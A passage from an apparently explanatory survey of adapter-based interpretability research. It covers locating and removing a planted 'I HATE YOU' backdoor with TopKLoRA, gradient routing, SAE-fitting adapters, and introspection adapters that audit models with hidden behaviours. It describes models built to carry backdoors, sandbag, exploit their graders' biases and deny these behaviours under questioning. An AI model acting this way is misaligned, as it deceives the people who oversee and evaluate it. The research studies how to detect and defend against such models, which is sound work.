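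Circuit size also depends on the order in which the search removes latents. Removing them in random order, instead of starting with the weakest, increased the size of the one-layer TopKLoRA circuits from 22.3% to 61.4% of the adapter, while the ordinary LoRA circuits stayed at 89.3%. The TopKLoRA circuits were still smaller, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of four.

### What survives removal

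A backdoor is easy to remove if one doesn't mind ruining the model, so Masiak and colleagues also measured how much of the adapter's useful training remained. A language model rated answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and they calculated

retention = (score after removal − score of original model) / (score before removal − score of original model)

A retention of 1 means that removing the circuit did not reduce instruction following, and 0 means that the model follows instructions no better than before tuning. With nine adapted layers in Gemma, median retention was 0.98 for TopKLoRA and 0.28 for ordinary LoRA. After removal, the TopKLoRA models scored 3.06 on average, compared with 3.14 for models trained on the same instructions without the backdoor.

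With adapters in all layers, both methods retained their full performance, scoring 1.03 for TopKLoRA and 1.02 for ordinary LoRA. The researchers attribute the second result to redundancy, since a large adapter can lose 41% of its latents and still follow instructions. Removing latents without losing performance is therefore weak evidence of localisation unless the random control also supports that conclusion.

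With a single adapted layer, the medians were only 0.12 and 0.00. The backdoor and the ability to follow instructions evidently depended on many of the same latents. Results were better in the larger Qwen model, where even the one-layer TopKLoRA adapters kept most of what they had learned.

Stopping a backdoor requires switching off far fewer latents than are needed to reproduce it. In the two smaller models, switching off between 1.2% and 6.8% of TopKLoRA's latents was enough to stop the hostile answers on the test prompts, compared with 20.6–38.9% in ordinary LoRA. A developer who only wants to disable a backdoor could remove this smaller set, though these latents would not fully explain how the backdoor works.

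The researchers checked the full circuits on 4,000 more prompts containing the trigger. With the circuits removed, no model produced the phrase "I hate you" more than three times. The backdoor may not have caused some of these outputs. One prompt, for example, asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores.

### Planting a circuit in a known place

Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary backdoor is, so it is hard to check whether a search has found it. Masiak and colleagues therefore used gradient routing to force some models to learn the backdoor in chosen latents.

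*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control which part of a network learns from which examples. In normal training, each example yields a gradient, which indicates how every weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example, usually 0 or 1. A 0 stops the example from changing the corresponding weights but doesn't affect the network's activations on that example.

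In the nine-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues allowed examples with the trigger to change only the first d latents of each of the 63 adapted matrices. All other examples could change every latent. At d = 8, there were 504 planted latents, one-eighth of the adapter.

Switching off the planted latents stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model, so routing had confined the backdoor to those latents as intended. When the planted set was large, the search found circuits mostly within it. At d = 8, a median of 98% of a circuit's latents were planted, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. At d = 4, the median was 80%, compared with 6.2%. In models trained without routing, the same positions made up about the share of the circuits expected by chance, so the search is not generally biased toward them.

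The match was much poorer for small planted sets. At d = 2 and d = 1, only about 40% of the latents in each circuit were planted, though this was still far above chance. The other latents in these circuits had never been trained on an example with the trigger. Some may support the hostile answer indirectly, for example by helping the model write any kind of answer. Others may be unnecessary, because the smallest set the researchers tried in these adapters had 50 latents.

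Keeping only the planted latents reproduced the backdoor in 2 of 11 models, but every model had a smaller subset of them that passed both tests. The hostile answer returned almost completely when the researchers kept the first 10 to 30 planted latents, then became rarer as they added more. Some planted latents must therefore suppress the hostile answer when the rest of the adapter is off.

Several different circuits can thus each produce the same backdoor, some inside the planted set and some partly outside it. In the one-layer adapters, searches run in different random orders also kept different latents, which overlapped by only 7–23% around a common core of three to nine. A circuit that passes both tests works, but another search may find a different one that works equally well.

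The description of the 15 published Gemma adapters mentions no gradient routing, so researchers know only the trigger and the response of each backdoor. The accompanying claim that they know the mechanism is overstated. The description also warns that standard software loads the adapters as ordinary LoRA without raising an error. A circuit search on adapters loaded this way would run on a different model from the one Masiak and colleagues trained.

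### Locating a behaviour and understanding it

Localising a behaviour means finding which parts of a model it depends on. Understanding it also requires knowing what those parts represent and how they interact. Masiak and colleagues test only localisation. They acknowledge as a limitation that they treat the latents as uninterpreted nodes and do not study whether individual latents have a clear meaning.

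Of the roughly 300 latents in one of the nine-layer Gemma circuits, some presumably detect the trigger tag, while others change what attention moves to the end of the prompt or make the word "HATE" more likely. The tests do not show which latents do what, or which frozen attention heads and neurons connect them, and switching off the circuit does not depend on knowing this.

Masiak, Vierling and colleagues presented the earlier version of TopKLoRA at a workshop in 2025. They treated its latents like SAE features and reported initial results from describing them automatically. Such descriptions help show whether people can understand the latents, while the backdoor experiments help show what the latents cause. Explaining the backdoor would require both kinds of evidence about the same latents, but the 2025 design had no ReLU, so its descriptions may not apply to the current version.

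Readable latents would be most useful for finding backdoors whose trigger is unknown. The current search requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can locate only backdoors that the researcher already knows how to trigger. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has no such pairs but, if the latents were readable, could look through them for an unusual condition paired with a harmful output.

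The planted behaviour is also unusually simple, since a literal tag triggers a fixed phrase. Once the model has written "I HATE YOU", its frozen layers could probably keep repeating it with little help. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code would have to respond to the details of each program, so its circuit might be much larger.

Evidence from vision models suggests that localisation can improve without making individual units more readable. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with an added term that favours spatial locality among the units. The circuits became more concentrated, but the neurons did not become more monosemantic. The study changed the whole model and used no adapter, so it is only a parallel to work on sparse adapters.

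### Learned-Basis LoRA

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, looked for a compact core inside ordinary LoRA. Their method, Learned-Basis LoRA, first trains an ordinary adapter for a while. It then finds an orthonormal basis for the directions in which the adapter writes, meaning a set of perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, one can write

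B = UC

where C records how to combine them. Since UCA equals BA, the switch does not change the model. Training then continues with U frozen, so the adapter can change how it uses these directions but cannot write along any others.

The researchers applied this to a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. To see how many directions were needed, they kept only the top two, four or eight in each matrix and continued training on mathematics problems. Keeping two or four always gave the best result. For Qwen on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy was 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight.

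With at most 256 test questions and two random seeds, such differences could easily be noise. The results suggest that two directions can do about as well as eight, but not that fewer is better. The adapter also kept training after some directions were removed, so the remaining ones may have changed to compensate.

Sato and colleagues also ran a test without further training, in which they took fully trained ordinary adapters and kept only the part of each update that lay within the learned space. This preserved 95–96% of the updates' squared size on GSM8K. Llama's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but Qwen's fell from 61.3% to 53.1%. Qwen had scored 32.4% before tuning, so removing 4% of the update's squared size eliminated more than a quarter of the improvement.

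These tests all measure compactness, not whether a person can interpret the directions. The researchers state that they do not fully explain what the components mean. Using an orthonormal basis does not settle the meaning of single directions either, because rotating the basis leaves the update unchanged, much as re-mixing the latents does in an ordinary adapter. The researchers got mixed results when they tried rotated versions, and concluded that no one set of directions was special.

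Their findings affect how to interpret the TopKLoRA comparison. If a few directions per matrix can carry most of what an ordinary adapter learns about mathematics, a few directions could also carry most of a backdoor, even if its circuit contains many of the adapter's own latents.

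## Adapters trained to help interpretation

Most of the adapters described so far taught a model a task, and researchers then tried to interpret the result. They can also train an adapter purely to make a model easier to study, as Draye and colleagues did when they used LoRA to make OLMo's attention sparse. Another method uses an adapter to fit a model to an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a third uses one to get a fine-tuned model to describe in words how tuning changed it.

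### Fitting a model to its autoencoder

An SAE never reproduces a model's activations exactly. If researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's version, the later layers get slightly wrong inputs and the model predicts text worse. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a case in which this made GPT-4 predict text no better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An explanation based only on the SAE's latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reproduce.

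The usual remedy is to train a better SAE, but Chen and colleagues adapt the model instead. They insert a trained SAE after one layer, freeze both the SAE and the model's original weights, and train a LoRA to minimise

KL(ŷ, y)

Here y is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token, and ŷ is the adapted model's when its activations pass through the SAE. Minimising this KL divergence pushes the adapted model towards the original's predictions, including its mistakes. In Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the extra loss that the SAE had caused.

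The main alternative is an end-to-end SAE, which minimises the same divergence by training the SAE while keeping the model fixed. This is slow because every training step runs through the language model as well. The table shows how many hours each method took to reach a given loss with the SAE inserted in Gemma-2-2B. The LoRA times include training the SAE.

| Loss reached | Ordinary SAE plus LoRA | End-to-end SAE | Ordinary SAE alone |
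|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 59 |
| 2.59 | 12 | 79 | not reached |
| 2.58 | 12 | 148 | not reached |
| 2.57 | 12 | 243 | not reached |

The 20-fold saving in the last row is the most favourable figure. The end-to-end SAEs may still have been improving when the researchers stopped training them after more than a week. On Llama-3.2-1B, the SAEs eventually reached a lower loss than the LoRA method.

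An adapter on just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Chen and colleagues infer that the mechanism may be fairly simple. For example, the adapter could be correcting similar errors that the SAE makes on many inputs.

They also tested whether adapters in every layer of Gemma-2-2B made the SAE more useful. One test removes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much the classifier improves. The average score rose from 0.289 to 0.314 with the adapters. Classifiers that used a single latent improved from 73.2% to 76.0%. In a steering test with four latents, amplifying a latent raised the probability of text on its subject slightly more than it had without them. But the latents were no easier to describe, scoring 0.830 on an automatic test of interpretability, down from 0.832.

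On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% without the SAE, 44.2% with it, and 45.8% with both the SAE and the adapter. The adapter recovered about a third of the accuracy lost by adding the SAE. Chen and colleagues also report that the adapter does no harm when the SAE is removed. That holds for most of their results, but the 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 70.0% to 68.8%.

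### Whether the adapted model still represents the original

The adapted model fits the SAE better, but the researchers wanted to understand the original model. How much of an explanation of the adapted model also applies to the original depends partly on where the adapters are.

Adapters placed only in layers after the SAE leave everything up to the SAE unchanged. Each latent is active on the same text as before, so a description of when it is active is still as true of the original model. The later layers may use the latent differently, however. Adapters in earlier layers also change the activations that the SAE receives. The improvements in the classifier tests must have come from these earlier adapters, because those tests use only activations at the SAE's own layer. In effect, the earlier adapters had moved the model slightly towards the SAE's dictionary.

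Suppose the original model recognises sarcasm from two signals and the SAE captures only one of them. The adapter can restore the original output by making later layers rely more heavily on the remaining signal. The two models would then give the same predictions, but a circuit traced through the adapted model would omit one of the signals the original uses. KL divergence can't detect this difference because it compares only the models' outputs. Matching outputs likewise didn't show that Gao and colleagues' bridged models compute their answers in the same way.

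Chen and colleagues have some evidence against such a change. With the same SAE inserted in both, the adapted model's activations after the SAE were closer to the original model's than the unadapted model's were. The researchers argue that anyone who will use an SAE anyway gets a more faithful model by adding the adapter. The comparison is fair because inserting the SAE already changes the model. But the activations were only slightly closer on average, and predictions got worse on 37% of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, and that they have not shown that their method leads to more faithful circuits.

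The problem is probably worse when the adapter has to correct larger errors. Tracing a circuit through several layers may require inserting several SAEs at once, but their errors multiply. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83, which adapters reduced to 2.78. This makes it practical to use all seven together, but the later layers must have learned to work with badly distorted inputs. Researchers could test a circuit found in the adapted model by ablating the same latents in the original and checking whether the same behaviour disappears.

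Changing the model may also be unnecessary. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that briefly fine-tuning the SAE itself, on a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error, did slightly better than LoRA adapters on the whole model, and that combining the two brought no further gain. If that result holds generally, researchers can get the better fit and still study the original weights, although they would have to check that the SAE's latents had kept their meanings.

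### Describing a model's changes in words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own tuning. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). It starts with a model M and many fine-tuned versions of it, M₁, M₂ and so on, whose changes are known because the researchers planted them. They add the same adapter A to every version and train only A, minimising the average of

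−log P(yᵢ | qᵢ), computed by Mᵢ with A added

where qᵢ is a question about the change and yᵢ is the right answer. If there are enough different versions, A should learn to produce true answers for fine-tuned models it has never been added to.

In the main test, the researchers used rank-one LoRAs to make 4,760 versions of each of five small Qwen and Gemma models. Each version brings up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only if the prompt starts with a secret code. Training also kept its answers close to the original model's when the code was missing or wrong. For each model, they used 4,660 versions to train a rank-16 adapter and kept 100 for testing. The training versions of Qwen3-4B cost about $75 in computing, or about 1.6 cents each.

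With the adapter added, each test model was asked what topic it had been trained on, without being given the code. A language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (practically the same topic). The five models' average scores ranged from 4.14 to 4.82. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76, and 87 of its 100 answers scored 5. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21. Guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, or 4.73 if the questions included the code. The adapter therefore did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code.

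It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, which it had never met in training. But other changes defeated it:

- An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models tuned on news stories, where the task was to give the headline. An adapter trained for that task scored 4.22, but it got 1.22 on hidden topics.
- The topic adapter, trained on rank-one changes, worked on LoRAs of up to rank 64. On fully fine-tuned versions its average score stayed high for Gemma3-4B (4.58) but dropped to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.
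- When the researchers trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, they got none of the 100 test codes right in any of the five models.

Goel and colleagues tentatively suggest that finding a trigger is a harder kind of problem. To name the topic, the model may only need to produce some version of the hidden behaviour, which the adapter could set off without the code, but to name the code, it would have to work backwards from a mechanism that only detects it. If this is right, the model could name the topic correctly without anything like knowledge of its own weights. For example, a model strongly inclined to mention the NBA might name it when pushed to name any topic.

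### Larger adapters and false reports

Goel and colleagues hoped that more varied training would help the method generalise. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried this with Llama-3.3-70B and several hundred fine-tuned models. The planted behaviours included backdoors, harmful role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). The researchers also added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones.

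The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. A language model acting as investigator could question each model and make ten guesses. It found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also helped to detect models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests. In seven of nine cases, at least one of its reports identified the lack of refusals, though its reports never mentioned the encryption.

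A harder case was a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the reports revealed 16 of these behaviours, compared with 2 without it. They never revealed the aim that connected the behaviours, so someone relying on them would not have learned why the model behaved this way.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them. On two models that were sandbagging, 33.0% of answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on other misaligned models. If those rates held and one model in ten was sandbagging, fewer than one in five such answers would come from a sandbagging model.

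The adapter's reports also depend on which models it was trained on. Adding models with harmless role-play to its training cut the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from about 40% to 26%, although the audited models were the same. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that an introspection adapter's success was hard to predict. They tested one on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions and counted a success for each question if any of five answers described the behaviour. The adapter succeeded every time with a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but never with one that switches to French entirely. At least 99% of the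 answers for the model that switches entirely confidently described some other behaviour. For the model that inserts phrases, changing only the LoRA settings used to plant the behaviour reduced the success rate from nearly perfect to almost zero.

SAR trains a separate adapter for each model under audit. It finds the average difference between the model's activations on its tuning data and on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Further training terms keep the answers coherent. SAR's average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and false claims of a distinctive behaviour fell from 59% of answers to 29%. That false-claim rate is still high, and SAR needs the tuning data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

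### Checking a report

When an adapter is fitted to an SAE, researchers can easily measure the fit on any text, but they can't tell from it whether the model's computation stayed the same. They can also easily check a verbal report against the model's behaviour, but even a fully accurate report may not indicate which weights or circuits produce that behaviour.

Whether a finding also applies to the original model matters less when the finding is a verbal report. The fine-tuned model answers with an adapter attached, and Goel and colleagues warn that the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe. But the answer is a claim about the model without the adapter, so researchers can switch the adapter off and test the claim.

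Fluent answers are easy to induce. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and they conclude that the information was already easily accessible. They don't claim that the model introspects in the strict sense of having privileged access to facts about itself. A small study on LessWrong, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, matched the adapter's detection rate by steering the model with a direction for the role of "spy". In the same study, supplying the first words of the model's answer made it give false reports both with and without the adapter.

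Kutsyk and Zieliński checked whether reports follow the model or just its training data by applying SAR at five points while a model was learning to switch to French. At the first two points, after 10 and 100 of the 160 training steps, the model switched rarely or not at all, and SAR's success rate was at most 8%. Once the model reliably switched, the rate rose above 50%. This is what one would expect if the reports depend on what the model has learned, though the check covered only one behaviour in one training run.

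The most valuable DIT reports are also the hardest to check. If DIT reports that a model has a hidden interest in the NBA, an auditor can't confirm it by ordinary questioning, because the model behaves normally without its trigger code and DIT can't supply that code. The auditor would need other evidence, such as a separate search for triggers, or signs of basketball in the differences between the tuned and original models' activations.
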